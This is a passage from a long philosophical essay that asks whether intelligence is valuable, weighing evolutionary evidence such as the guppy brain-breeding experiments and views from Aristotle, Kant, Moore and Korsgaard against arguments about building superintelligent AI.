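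A proper test would compare animals that had different brains but were similar in size, diet and habitat. The paper's examples don't do this. It mentions large predatory dinosaurs and marine reptiles with keen senses among the victims, but these were large animals, which generally fared badly. It also mentions ammonites for their complex control of buoyancy, which has little to do with intelligence. The ability to eat many kinds of food did help animals survive, and it may depend partly on learning.

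The later evolution of mammals is more informative. The paper notes that their brains grew after the dinosaurs had gone, and suggests that intelligence helps animals exploit new opportunities more than it helps them survive a crisis. *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (Ornella Bertrand and colleagues, 2022) estimated brain size from CT scans of fossil skulls and found a more complicated sequence. For roughly the first ten million years after the asteroid, mammals' bodies grew faster than their brains, so their brains became smaller relative to their bodies. Several lineages separately evolved relatively large brains only after that, mostly through growth in the regions that process the senses.

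Bertrand and colleagues think that large bodies were more advantageous than larger brains while many niches were empty, and that larger brains became worthwhile once ecosystems were crowded and competition was fierce.

### What a brain costs

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy at rest. Gram for gram, it uses about twelve times as much energy as the rest of the body. An animal with such a brain has to find more food or use less energy on something else.

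According to the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995, better food let our ancestors manage with smaller guts, and the energy saved on digestion fuelled larger brains. Wilcox, in *Expensive Organs*, cautions that comparisons among primates do not support this trade-off, so our ancestors may have met the energy needs of larger brains in other ways.

A large brain also takes a long time to grow and fill with knowledge. Econlib (2005) describes an argument by the economist Arthur Robson, who treats a child as an investment. Hunter-gatherer parents feed a child for many years before it can contribute enough in return. If our ancestors had died as young as chimpanzees do, too few children would have lived long enough to make this worthwhile. So our intelligence may have depended on longer lives as well as led to them.

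Better learning can have drawbacks, even for an insect. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let fruit flies choose between two fruit-flavoured foods, one of which contained bitter quinine. They later offered both foods without quinine and bred from the eggs of flies that still avoided the previously bitter flavour. Over the generations the flies became better learners, but their larvae competed less well for food, as Mery and Kawecki reported in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003). The larvae had this disadvantage whether or not they would ever use their better learning as adults.

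These burdens come from growing and running a mind inside an animal. Kurzweil's cloud computers would also need energy, but the width of the birth canal and the length of childhood would not limit them.

### Breeding guppies for bigger brains

The most direct evidence on whether the benefits of a larger brain outweigh its drawbacks comes from guppies, small freshwater fish that breed quickly. Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues started with three groups of 75 pairs. Weighing a brain meant killing the fish, so they let each pair breed before dissecting the parents, then kept the young of the pairs with the largest or smallest brains for their body size. After two generations, relative brain size differed by 9 percent between the large-brained and small-brained lines.

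The larger-brained female fish did better on a task in which they had to learn whether food was near a card with two symbols or a card with four (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013, *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*). But fish from the large-brained lines also developed smaller guts and produced fewer offspring.

Two other biologists, Healy and Rowe, questioned whether the task measured intelligence. They suggested that the large-brained fish might have needed more food and so had more practice, or might have preferred four symbols to two. Kotrschal and colleagues answered that every fish had eaten during training, because it got no other food, and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no clear preference. These answers are reasonable, although failing to find a preference doesn't quite show that there is none.

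Later experiments gave mixed results. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, found that large-brained males learned their way through a maze to a female faster. Another experiment, reported in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, tested 96 females from the seventh generation. By then the researchers had already measured a 15.4 percent difference in relative brain size and an 11.9 percent difference in the number of neurons. The fish had to keep revising what they had learned as the rewarded choice changed, and brain size did not predict the learning strategies they used. A larger brain seems to help guppies with some kinds of learning without changing how they approach all of them.

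The team then tested survival in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015). They built six artificial streams with gravel beds and shallow refuges, and put 800 adult guppies in each, divided equally by sex and brain size. After several weeks they added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream and counted the survivors every week. After 13 weeks with the predator, about 50 percent of the large-brained females were alive, compared with about 44 percent of the small-brained ones. There was no real difference among males, with about 38 percent of the large-brained fish and 40 percent of the small-brained fish alive.

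The large-brained males were also more colourful, and Kotrschal and colleagues suspect that this made them easier to see and cancelled any benefit from being cleverer. The large-brained females may have survived by being more careful. Guppies often swim up to a predator to inspect it, which is risky. In *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* (2015), van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which large-brained females spent less time inspecting a model predator.

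However, a later study, *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, found that the link between brain size and surviving predation depended on body size. Among large females, survivors had relatively larger brains than fish that had faced no predator, but among small females, survivors had relatively smaller ones. Predators may hunt fish of different sizes in different ways, and a small fish may be less able to sustain a large brain.

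Even the clear result for females in the streams doesn't establish that selection would favour larger brains. Large-brained females were about 15 percent more likely to survive, but fish from their lines had fewer young. The survival experiment counted only the original fish, not their descendants, so it doesn't show which effect was greater. Brain size in guppies is highly heritable, and two generations of breeding were enough to change it. If larger brains had brought a large net advantage in the rivers of Trinidad, where the fish came from, natural selection would probably have enlarged them already. This suggests that the costs and benefits there were roughly in balance.

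Aiello said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of extending the conclusions beyond guppies and wanted to see similar experiments on mammals such as mice.

### Safer individuals, more vulnerable species

In the wild, species with larger brains seem to live more safely. Daniel Sol and colleagues found in 2007 that bird species with larger brains for their body size had lower death rates. Larger-brained birds are also better at colonising cities. When people introduce animals to a new region, larger-brained species of mammals, birds and reptiles are more likely to establish themselves, but larger-brained fish are not. Biologists explain this with the cognitive buffer hypothesis, the idea that a large brain protects an animal from unfamiliar dangers by letting it invent new responses.

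These are correlations between species, and the cause may partly run the other way. By Robson's logic, animals that already live long have more time for the benefits of a large brain to outweigh its drawbacks, so safety could lead to intelligence as well as result from it. But the success of larger-brained animals in new places is what we would expect if intelligence were useful beyond the problems it first evolved to solve. This counts somewhat against the critics' view of intelligence as a solution to a few ancestral problems.

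However, Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues reported in 2016 that larger-brained mammal species were more vulnerable to extinction, because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters. An orangutan has a baby only once every seven or eight years, so a population that loses half its members may need decades to recover, while a mouse population can recover in a season or two.

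*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* concludes from this result and the one for birds that a trait can help individuals while harming the species. That is possible, because selection favours traits that leave more offspring now, even if they make the species more likely to die out later. But the two results come from different classes of animals, and the mammals are vulnerable to today's threats, which are largely hunting and the loss of habitat to people. A slow-breeding ape might have been quite secure before people posed those threats.

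### Did bigger brains keep paying off for our ancestors?

In the human lineage, at least, the benefits of greater intelligence must have outweighed the drawbacks for a long time. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky used this to argue about how much intelligence benefited our ancestors, as part of his inquiry into whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves.

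An animal can use energy for its brain, its immune system or anything else in its body, and selection tends to favour the allocation that produces the most surviving offspring. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If further thinking were of little use, as it might be to a hunter who can already outwit deer, the brain should shrink and the saved energy should go elsewhere. Yet as our ancestors' brains became better designed, they also grew. Yudkowsky infers that extra thinking still brought substantial benefits, and that better designs made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on lighting overall.

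The mathematics of natural selection supports part of this. Suppose a mutation raises the expected number of surviving offspring by a small fraction s in a population of N. Its chance of spreading to everyone is about 2s, and if it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With an advantage of 3 percent in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6 percent and the time is about 875 generations, or about 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. A mutation with a tenth of that advantage would be a tenth as likely to spread and would take about ten times as long. A long series of changes that each brought almost no benefit would have been very unlikely to spread.

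However, if our ancestors preferred clever mates, people slightly cleverer than their rivals could have had many more children without being any better at finding food or escaping predators. Strong sexual selection also produced the peacock's tail, which doesn't help the peacock to fly. Yudkowsky accepts that sexual selection for intelligence would make it look more useful than it was.

The pressure for larger brains also seems to have eased. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and some people today have unusually large heads but did not endanger their mothers at birth. Yudkowsky therefore concludes that very recent evolution has not selected strongly for brain size as such. Selection for intelligence could still have continued, since brains could have become more efficient without growing. Miles argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* that this selection did stop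 once culture began to hold large groups together, but he gives no measurements to support this.

Natural selection probably kept favouring greater intelligence in one line of apes as their brains grew about fourfold over a few million years. We can't tell from that record how long this would have continued if brains could have grown much larger.

### When intelligence helps survival

The philosopher Kim Sterelny calls an environment "transparent" if simple responses are enough to cope with it and "translucent" if an animal has to work harder to keep track of what matters. The evidence from animals fits this distinction fairly well. A sponge lives in a transparent environment, while a bird that has just arrived in a city or a mammal surrounded by capable competitors lives in a translucent one. Even in a translucent environment, a larger brain helps only if the animal can feed it and lives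 long enough to use it.

Intelligence mainly benefits individuals and their offspring. A useful mutation takes thousands of years to spread, and over that time selection depends on their success, which was enough to enlarge the brain repeatedly in some lineages. It doesn't follow that their species will last longer, and slow breeding may make extinction more likely. There is no good evidence either way about whether human-level intelligence is favoured over hundreds of millions of years, because it has not existed for long enough.

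Intelligence could still turn out to have a survival value that no other trait has had. Sagan argued that any civilisation that lasts long enough must learn to detect and deflect asteroids, and he put the chance of an impact that would destroy civilisation at about one in 2,000 over the next century. Mayr objected that surviving earlier impacts would not have selected anyone for skill in electronics. That is true, but a trait can protect a species from dangers that had no part in its evolution. In 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, which no other species has done. Intelligence has also given us new ways to destroy ourselves, and we have had both abilities for less than a century.

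## Does the evolutionary origin of intelligence count against its value?

Suppose the fossil record were clearer and showed that every intelligent lineage had died out early. Kurzweil's critics could then conclude that intelligence is not good, because it did not help lineages last. They could conclude that we overrate it because we happen to be intelligent. Or they could conclude only that people who want to build far more intelligent machines have lost one premise of their argument. People often conflate these claims, but each needs separate support.

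### Killing cubs and proving theorems

When a male lion takes over a pride, he often kills the cubs that are not his, and their mothers soon become willing to mate with him. The behaviour is probably an adaptation, because he leaves more offspring that way, but people don't admire it for being one.

By contrast, the ability to follow a proof about prime numbers can't have done much for anyone's reproduction. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten, according to Bostrom and Sandberg's *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), which also notes that people with higher IQs have fewer children in many modern societies. Few people would think less of mathematics after learning this.

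David Hume pointed out that factual premises alone do not support a conclusion about what ought to be. To get from "intelligence shortened lineages" to "intelligence is bad", we have to add the premise that whatever shortens a lineage is bad. That premise is hard to believe once stated. David Klotz, in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, mentions sulphur-metabolising bacteria whose form has hardly changed in 2.3 billion years, and if lasting made a way of life good, theirs would be among the best on Earth.

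An evolutionary advantage doesn't show that intelligence is good, either. Kurzweil may be right that brains gave animals such an advantage, but lions also get one from killing cubs, and that doesn't make the killing good.

Survival still matters. Klotz calls persistence the precondition for all other measures of success, and he is right that an extinct species achieves nothing more. But survival can be necessary for success without being the measure of it, just as a concert needs a hall that stays up but isn't judged by the hall's age. If intelligence made extinction more likely, that would be a serious drawback to weigh against whatever else it makes possible.

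### The reasoning cheetah

Klotz imagines a cheetah that can reason about evolution. It might well conclude that speed is the most valuable trait a species can have, and a blue whale might say the same about size. He suspects that people make the same mistake about intelligence. We measure success by technology, culture and control over the environment, all of which intelligence produces, so we rank our own species first.

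This is a fair criticism of the boast that humans are the most successful species, but it is less convincing as a criticism of valuing intelligence. A judge with a stake in a case may still reach the right verdict, though her stake is a reason to check her arguments.

We also don't prize everything we are unusually good at. Humans sweat more than almost any other mammal, which probably helped our ancestors run long distances in the heat, but philosophers don't claim that sweating makes us superior to other animals. So self-flattery can't fully explain why people single out intelligence.

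Klotz's cheetah example is also odd, because a cheetah can't assess speed by running. It has to think to compare speed with size, so Klotz must first give it some of our intelligence. He accepts that nobody could argue against the value of general intelligence without having it. But nobody could argue without lungs either, so this point alone is a weak defence of intelligence's value.

Klotz's own standard, how long a lineage lasts, is still a choice of what to care about, as he admits. If we should distrust a cheetah that prizes speed, we might also question why we prize survival, since we descend from four billion years of survivors.

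### What Street's argument would discredit

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. She lists judgements that people make in nearly every culture, including that we have a reason to do whatever promotes our survival, that we should put our own children before strangers, and that we should return favours. Natural selection would have favoured such judgements, since an ancestor who saw danger as a reason to jump off a cliff, for example, would have left few descendants.

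Street thinks evolution's influence on our values is mostly indirect. Animals inherit inclinations, such as a bird's urge to feed its young, and people have built considered judgements on similar inclinations. If we had evolved like lions, we might see little wrong with killing another male's offspring. If we had evolved like ants, we might value our own lives only as far as they served the colony.

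Her target is realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes. Realists have to explain how natural selection is related to these truths, and Street thinks both possible answers fail:

- Perhaps there is no relation. Then selection has pushed our values around as wind and tide push a boat that is meant to reach Bermuda. The boat might drift there, but only by luck. Careful reflection won't steer it back, because we can test our values only against our other values, and those have drifted too.
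- Perhaps selection led us towards the truth. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that our ability to respond to reasons might be to us what speed is to the cheetah. Street replies that there is a simpler explanation. Parents who judged that they should look after their children left more descendants because they looked after them, whether or not the judgement was true. Her explanation also covers inclinations that many of us reject, such as treating outsiders worse than our own group.

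Street allows that some things are good, but she concludes that what is good depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things, once they have tested those attitudes against one another.

A critic who uses this argument against our esteem for intelligence must apply it first to survival. Survival heads Street's list, and selection explains our attachment to it far more directly than it explains anyone's admiration for mathematicians. The critic could correctly reply that Street means a person's own survival, and that selection did not make anyone care whether a lineage lasts 400 million years. But then the concern for lineages must come from reflecting on our other values, and if evolution has corrupted those, the concern is no more trustworthy than the esteem for intelligence.

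Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, finds the same difficulty in ethics generally. Such arguments assume that there are objective values that we can be wrong about, and people who use them against a few chosen beliefs face a parallel argument against all the rest. He makes this objection in *Evolution and impartiality* (2014) to Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who had argued that evolution undermines the case for favouring ourselves and our families but not the case for universal benevolence. Kahane replies that if their argument works, we must also give up our conviction that suffering is bad.

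Some realists answer Street by supposing that survival really is good, at least to some extent. If so, selection would have pushed us towards some true values without luck, because it favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors survive. Street would say this assumes what the realists need to prove. If their answer does work, it rescues Klotz's yardstick, but it also means we can't dismiss a value just because it evolved.

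If Street is right, the origin of our esteem for intelligence matters even less, and the test is whether that esteem is consistent with everything else we care about. For many people, the bias against outsiders fails this test. Contempt for people with intellectual disabilities would probably fail it too, while the pleasure of finally understanding something would probably pass.

### Who has to prove what?

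Klotz grants the objection that we can learn from evolution only what has happened, and he doesn't claim to derive values from it. He replies that the case for building artificial general intelligence depends on the factual premise that general intelligence has obvious and enormous value, and that the evolutionary record leaves this premise unproven.

He then applies a strong form of the precautionary principle, which holds that when an action threatens serious or irreversible harm, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay precautions. He infers that people who want to build such machines bear the burden of proving that the risks are manageable, but he does not call for a ban.

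The reply to Hume's objection is sound. If an engineer recommends a bridge design because bridges like it have stood for centuries, it is relevant that the oldest is ten years old, even though no fact about old bridges implies what anyone should build. But the reply does little damage to Kurzweil's case, because very little of that case rests on the missing premise. He promises cures for diseases, and the evidence that intelligence helps with disease comes from the history of medicine. People eradicated smallpox by working out how to vaccinate against it, and that will remain true even if our species dies out next century.

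Klotz disagrees, saying that the promise to solve pressing problems and improve human welfare is a claim about "survival-relevant value", so the evolutionary argument undermines it directly. But here he treats usefulness and the persistence of a lineage as the same thing, after distinguishing them at the start of his paper. A painkiller is useful even if it adds nothing to the survival of the species.

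Removing a reason for doing something also doesn't create a reason against it. For that, Klotz needs evidence that general intelligence is dangerous, and he has some. Our species took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. That history is a good reason to ask anyone building more powerful minds for evidence of safety. Klotz is probably right to put the burden of proof on them, but the survival of long-lived lineages such as horseshoe crabs adds almost no support for doing so.

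The precautionary principle must also be applied carefully, because waiting can do irreversible harm too. If a more intelligent machine would have found a cure for a disease ten years sooner, waiting to build it means that people die in those ten years who could have been saved.

### Why hasn't evolution done it already?

AI builders can object that machines need not share the weaknesses of evolved brains. Klotz replies that nobody understands general intelligence well enough to identify its harmful features and leave them out. Bostrom and Sandberg offer a more specific test for improvements to human beings, such as those made by drugs or genetic changes. They ask why we have not already evolved the improvement. If we can't think of a reason, the improvement may have a hidden drawback, and we should be very careful. They describe three kinds of reassuring reason, all of which apply to machines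 as well as brains.

Circumstances may have changed since our ancestors evolved. A newborn's brain accounts for about 60 percent of the energy its body uses, which was a heavy burden when food was scarce. Where food is plentiful, a brain that burned more calories would be well worth the extra food. Babies' heads also had to fit through the birth canal, and caesarean sections have partly removed that limit. An AI system has neither problem but faces other trade-offs, such as whether more computing power is worth the money.

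Bostrom and Sandberg are more cautious about taking stimulants to sleep less. Sleep saves energy, which matters less now that food is plentiful, but it also does other things that scientists don't fully understand.

We may also want different things from those that selection favoured. Imagine a genetic change that gave children better memories but required so much extra food in pregnancy, and such difficult births, that women had two children instead of six. Selection would have eliminated it, but many parents today would be happy with the exchange. Selection never shaped AI to leave descendants, but the companies that build it have their own purposes, so it matters whose wishes it serves. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that what is best for an individual may not be best for society. Similarly, a machine could serve its owner very well at everyone else's expense.

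Finally, natural selection may have been unable to make the improvement. It works with proteins in water, so it could hardly have produced a silicon chip. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, so no brain inside one could use the millions of watts that a data centre does. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) add in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* that an engineer can work out all the changes a goal requires and make them together, whereas selection usually has to proceed by small steps, none of which can do too much harm. For example, a surgeon can deliver a baby through the abdomen in minutes. Evolving a birth canal that bypassed the pelvis might also have allowed larger heads, but a half-formed one would presumably have been fatal.

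Selection is also slow. Even a useful mutation can take thousands of generations to spread, while a company can put an improved AI model on millions of computers in a day.

So we can learn little about how intelligent a machine could be from the limits that food and birth placed on our brains. Those limits also give us no reason to think evolution had already found the best amount of intelligence for us. But this removes only one reason to expect an improvement to go wrong, and doesn't show that the improvement would be good. Kurzweil's version has a further difficulty, because his extra layers would have to work with an evolved brain that nobody fully understands.

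Klotz's main worry, which has nothing to do with food or birth, is that every major capability general intelligence brings can also cause a catastrophe, whatever the mind is made of. "Every" is too strong, since Kurzweil's machine for reading print aloud to blind people has no obvious catastrophic use. But a mind that understands infection well enough to design a vaccine may well be able to design a pathogen too, and running it on silicon doesn't change this. To prevent a catastrophe, its designers would have to control what it wants or what it can do.

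### Would a mind good at everything be a free lunch?

Some sceptics think that evolution gives us a reason to doubt that superintelligence is possible. They compare it to an organism that is fitter than every other living thing in every habitat. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, hunt better than a pack of orcas and multiply faster than any microbe. Such an organism could not exist, because traits that help in one habitat tend to be a handicap in others.

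The sceptics say the same about minds. They think no single brain or artificial neural network could play perfect Go, bluff at poker, factor enormous numbers and instantly spot two matching pixels in the static on a television screen, because whatever made it better at some of these tasks would make it worse at others. On this view, no mind could be good at everything.

The sceptics draw on a group of mathematical results called the no free lunch theorems. Suppose someone watches two tosses of a coin and has to predict the third. The three tosses can come out in eight ways. If all eight are equally likely, the rule "predict the same as last time" is right in four of them, and so is every other rule. A rule that does better than another on some sequences must therefore do worse on others.

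This holds only if every possible sequence counts equally, and most possible sequences have no pattern to learn. Our world has many patterns. Where things tend to stay as they are, "the same as last time" is a better rule than its opposite, and the failures that offset this advantage occur in worlds that nobody inhabits. The theorems are therefore compatible with people being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems.

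Sceptics can still make the looser claim that real minds face trade-offs. This is true, and a specialist will probably always beat a generalist at some tasks when both have the same resources. But a mind has to give up one ability for another only when it is already making the best possible use of its resources. It can also get more resources, or switch between specialised programs as the task requires. Evolved abilities can also be far below the physical limit. Nothing can travel faster than light, but a jet is still far faster than a cheetah. To rule out superintelligence, sceptics would need to show that human minds are already close to the limit of what is possible. That would be surprising, because our ancestors had to feed their brains by foraging and fit them through a pelvis at birth.

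## Is intelligence good for its own sake?

If machines had cured every disease and ended poverty, and nobody had any problems left to solve, would it still be good for a mind far better than ours to exist? If so, intelligence has intrinsic value. Otherwise, it is valuable only for what it does, and more of it would add nothing once no useful work remained.

Philosophers have argued about a similar question since Aristotle, but most wrote about knowledge or thinking, which are not quite the same as intelligence.

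### From Aristotle to Hurka

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compared lives devoted to enjoyment, politics and contemplation, and ranked contemplation highest. He meant understanding what one has already found, ideally about God or the heavens, rather than the research that led to it. He ranked contemplation first mainly because people love it for itself alone, since they gain nothing from it beyond the contemplating.

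In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1986) uses the example of a doctor to explain why someone might admire an activity for being useless. Doctors cure people so that they can get on with their lives. If a doctor's life were the only good one, life would have no point once everyone was healthy. Making just laws and fighting just wars are also worthwhile only while something is wrong. Aristotle wanted an activity that would make life worth living even if nothing was wrong, so he asked how the gods spend their time. They have no debts to repay and no dangers to face, and he concluded that they contemplate. He also reports that Anaxagoras, an earlier philosopher, was asked why anyone would choose to be born and answered that it was to apprehend the heavens and the order of the whole universe.

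A mind far better than ours might understand that order far more fully. This is probably the best reason to think such a mind would be good even in a world without problems.

John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. This is surprising because Mill was a hedonist, someone who thinks that only pleasure is good for its own sake, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* calls him perhaps the most famous one. Mill argued that some pleasures are of higher quality than others, and that people who have experienced both kinds should judge between them. He thought they would never swap the pleasures of the intellect for a fool's contentment. But nobody has experienced both an ordinary mind and one far beyond it. Kurzweil's merged humans would be the first people qualified to compare the two,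 with today's humans in the position of Mill's fool.

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross imagined two worlds whose inhabitants are equally virtuous and equally happy, but in one of them people understand the universe far better. He thought nobody could doubt that the world with more understanding is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* gives his full list of goods as pleasure, virtue, knowledge and justice.

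The philosopher Thomas Hurka comes closest to valuing intelligence itself. In *Perfectionism* (1993), he argued that a good life develops the capacities central to human nature, including those for forming rational beliefs and carrying out rational plans. He values knowing a general principle that explains many things more than knowing an isolated fact, and carrying out a complex, far-reaching project more than a simple one. Carrying out such a project uses intelligence, which is the ability to achieve goals. But Hurka bases his view on human nature, so it is unclear how far it applies to a machine, or to a person whose mind is almost entirely machine.

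### Is the universe heading towards intelligence?

Kurzweil has a grander argument. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each of which builds on the one before:

1. The laws of physics produce atoms and chemistry.
2. Life appears, with DNA to describe each organism.
3. Animals evolve brains.
4. Humans create technology that stores and processes information.
5. Humans merge with their technology.
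6. Intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into what Kurzweil calls "computronium", matter arranged to compute as densely as possible.

In an earlier essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil writes that evolution moves towards greater complexity, knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love. People have described God as having all of these without limit, so he thinks evolution moves towards our idea of God without ever reaching it. He concludes that the purpose of life is to evolve, and that freeing thought from its biological limits is "an essential spiritual quest".

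The history of life doesn't show a general trend towards intelligence or love. Most lineages never became intelligent, and bacteria have not become more loving in the last two billion years. Even if everything were moving towards intelligence, that would not make intelligence good, just as the gradual burning out of the stars does not make darkness the purpose of the universe.

Kurzweil adds that his talk of destiny describes the result and is not the basis for his predictions. He thinks economic competition drives technology. At one of his companies, each slightly more intelligent version of its speech recognition software sold better than the last, and the company couldn't give away versions two generations old. This is good evidence that customers found intelligence useful, but it has no bearing on whether intelligence is worth having for its own sake.

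His list also includes beauty and love, which few people would deny are good for their own sake. A universe with more intelligence, beauty and love would surely be better than ours, but the beauty and love might account for all the improvement. To find out whether intelligence is also good for its own sake, we have to consider it without them.

### Is being able to think enough?

Aristotle, Mill, Ross and Hurka mostly praise what people do with their minds, such as contemplating, enjoying, knowing and carrying out plans. Intelligence is an ability, and people can have an ability without using it.

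We can adapt Ross's example to test whether intelligence is good apart from its use. Suppose that the people in two worlds are equal in virtue, happiness and knowledge. Those in the second world could learn ten times as fast, but they never use this ability and spend their spare time playing the same card game as people in the first. It is hard to see how the second world is better. We might regret the waste, but we would be regretting all that these people could have understood, so the value seems to be in the understanding.

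Aristotle would probably have agreed. When he asked what the gods do, he dismissed the idea that they sleep like Endymion, who in Greek myth slept forever. Korsgaard says that even health and virtue are pointless for someone who will never wake up.

A defender of intelligence could reply that ability and understanding aren't so easy to separate. Korsgaard's draft *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025) suggests that understanding something amounts to being able to explain it, at least to a mind like one's own. Someone who understands long division can also do sums she has never seen before. So if understanding is good for its own sake, some abilities are too. But people acquire these particular abilities by learning, and intelligence is more like the ability to acquire them. A baby who will become a great mathematician may already have an unusual gift, but she doesn't understand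 any mathematics yet.

Aristotle's contemplation is even further from the ability to achieve goals. He distinguished processes from activities. A process, such as building a house, aims at a result and ends when it reaches that result. An activity, such as seeing, is complete at every moment and has no aim beyond itself. Korsgaard illustrates the difference with walking. A person can walk to the bank quickly or slowly. She can also move her legs quickly while taking a walk, but she can't take the walk quickly, except in the sense of cutting it short.

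A more intelligent mind would finish the process of looking for a proof sooner, but what Aristotle admired was the activity of appreciating the proof once it is found. A superintelligence that proved a thousand theorems an hour and never dwelt on any of them might do nothing that he would have called contemplation.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross also held that knowledge is better than pleasure only when it at least partly fulfils a desire to know, which he considered a virtuous desire. A machine that contained all of physics but had no wish to know any of it would therefore lack what made Ross rank knowledge above pleasure.

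### Kant's scoundrel

Immanuel Kant opened the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) by declaring that only a good will is good without qualification. He wrote that understanding, wit and judgement are good for many purposes but can become extremely bad in someone with a bad will. He added that a scoundrel's coolness makes him both more dangerous and more detestable in our eyes.

Without the remark about detestability, we could reply that Kant had shown only that intelligence can have bad effects. Suppose the police arrest two would-be poisoners before their plans have any effects. One had a clumsy plan, while the other had invented a poison that no laboratory could detect. If intelligence always adds value, the second plan was better in at least one respect. Some people will accept this, since we can admire clever chemistry anywhere, but most of us would not be even slightly glad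 that the second poisoner was so clever.

Kant's objection allows that intelligence could be good for its own sake in a better person. Korsgaard argues in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996) that philosophers often confuse two contrasts. One is between means and ends, which are worth having for their own sake. The other is whether a thing's value comes from itself or from something outside it.

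*A Distinction in Value* (1999), by Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, explains that philosophers traditionally assumed that valuing a thing for its own sake meant valuing it for its internal properties. Shelly Kagan, one of the philosophers who challenged this assumption, gave the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. A museum might treasure the pen for its own sake and never write with it. But the pen's value comes from what Lincoln did with it, and an identical pen from the same maker would not have that value.

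Intelligence may be like Lincoln's pen. It could be valuable for its own sake in a decent person but not in a poisoner. The example of the poisoners would then show only that the value doesn't come from intelligence alone.

Philosophers disagree about how to describe such cases. In *Value Theory* (2014), Hurka considers the claim that pleasure is good only when a virtuous person feels it. On a strict view, a thing's intrinsic goodness can't depend on anything outside it, so the good thing here must be the combination of pleasure and virtue. On a looser view, the pleasure itself can contribute to the world's goodness, even though its contribution depends on the virtue. Both views can be applied to intelligence, and on both, giving the poisoner a better mind adds nothing good.

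Kant also rejected Aristotle's ranking of contemplation. He argued in the *Critique of Judgement* that the world gains no worth merely because someone knows it, and that contemplating the world is worthwhile only if the world already has some purpose. He also ranked the pleasures of understanding equally with physical pleasures, because we can enjoy either only if we happen to have the right sort of feelings. Aristotle could answer that the world's purpose is God, whose own activity is contemplation, but anyone who doesn't share his theology needs a different answer.

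### A vast intellect that feels nothing

The English philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test for what is good in itself. In *The Ideal*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he tells us to imagine a thing existing entirely alone and ask whether its existence would still be good. The test is meant for things that seem good only because we can't do without them. We can't live without air, for example, but a universe containing only air would have nothing good in it.

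Imagine a universe that contains one machine. It is far better than the best humans in every field of thought, and it spends eternity proving theorems and refining its theories of physics. It has no experiences, so it feels no curiosity or satisfaction in its work. Nobody else exists for it to help or harm. Is this universe any better than an empty one?

Kurzweil's computronium would be like this machine if its computing involved no experience. But he hopes and expects that consciousness will expand along with intelligence.

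Hedonists would say that the machine adds nothing, because it feels no pleasure. Moore was not a hedonist, but he thought that by far the greatest goods are certain states of consciousness, namely the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful things. In his view, someone who sees that a picture is beautiful but feels nothing misses a large part of what makes appreciation valuable.

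Korsgaard reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She argues that everything good must be good for someone, by which she mainly means a person or an animal. A carrot is good for a rabbit because it meets a rabbit's needs. If carrots were simply good, and their goodness passed to whoever had one, they would be good for cats too. In her view, nothing was good or bad until there was life. If a lifeless machine were alone in the universe, its intelligence would not be good for anyone.

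Her view also challenges Ross's comparison of two worlds. If the same people live in both, their greater knowledge can be better for them. If the two worlds have entirely different inhabitants, there is nobody for whom one is better than the other, so neither seems better. Korsgaard acknowledges that such consequences look counterintuitive, perhaps wildly so, and many philosophers would take them as a reason to reject her starting point.

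Someone who thinks knowledge is good wherever it exists could argue that a machine alone in the universe would have some value. But an encyclopedia alone in the universe would also contain a lot of information, and hardly anyone thinks that would be good. Unlike the encyclopedia, the machine works things out, but it isn't obvious why that should matter if nobody is aware of the results.

But failing Moore's test doesn't show that intelligence is valuable only as a means. Lincoln's pen would fail too, because the test removes everything that gives the pen its value. Moore himself warned against the related error of assuming that the value of a whole must equal the sum of the values of its parts. He held that a part that is worthless alone may still add a great deal to the whole.

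His example was hearing Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. The emotion it arouses would be worth little if the listener weren't aware of any notes. But a listener who heard every note and felt the right emotion would still miss the beauty if he couldn't grasp how the notes relate in melody and harmony. Grasping those relations takes some intelligence. So in a mind that can feel, intelligence may be part of what makes an experience good, as well as a cause of it.

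### Vallor on "superhuman" machines

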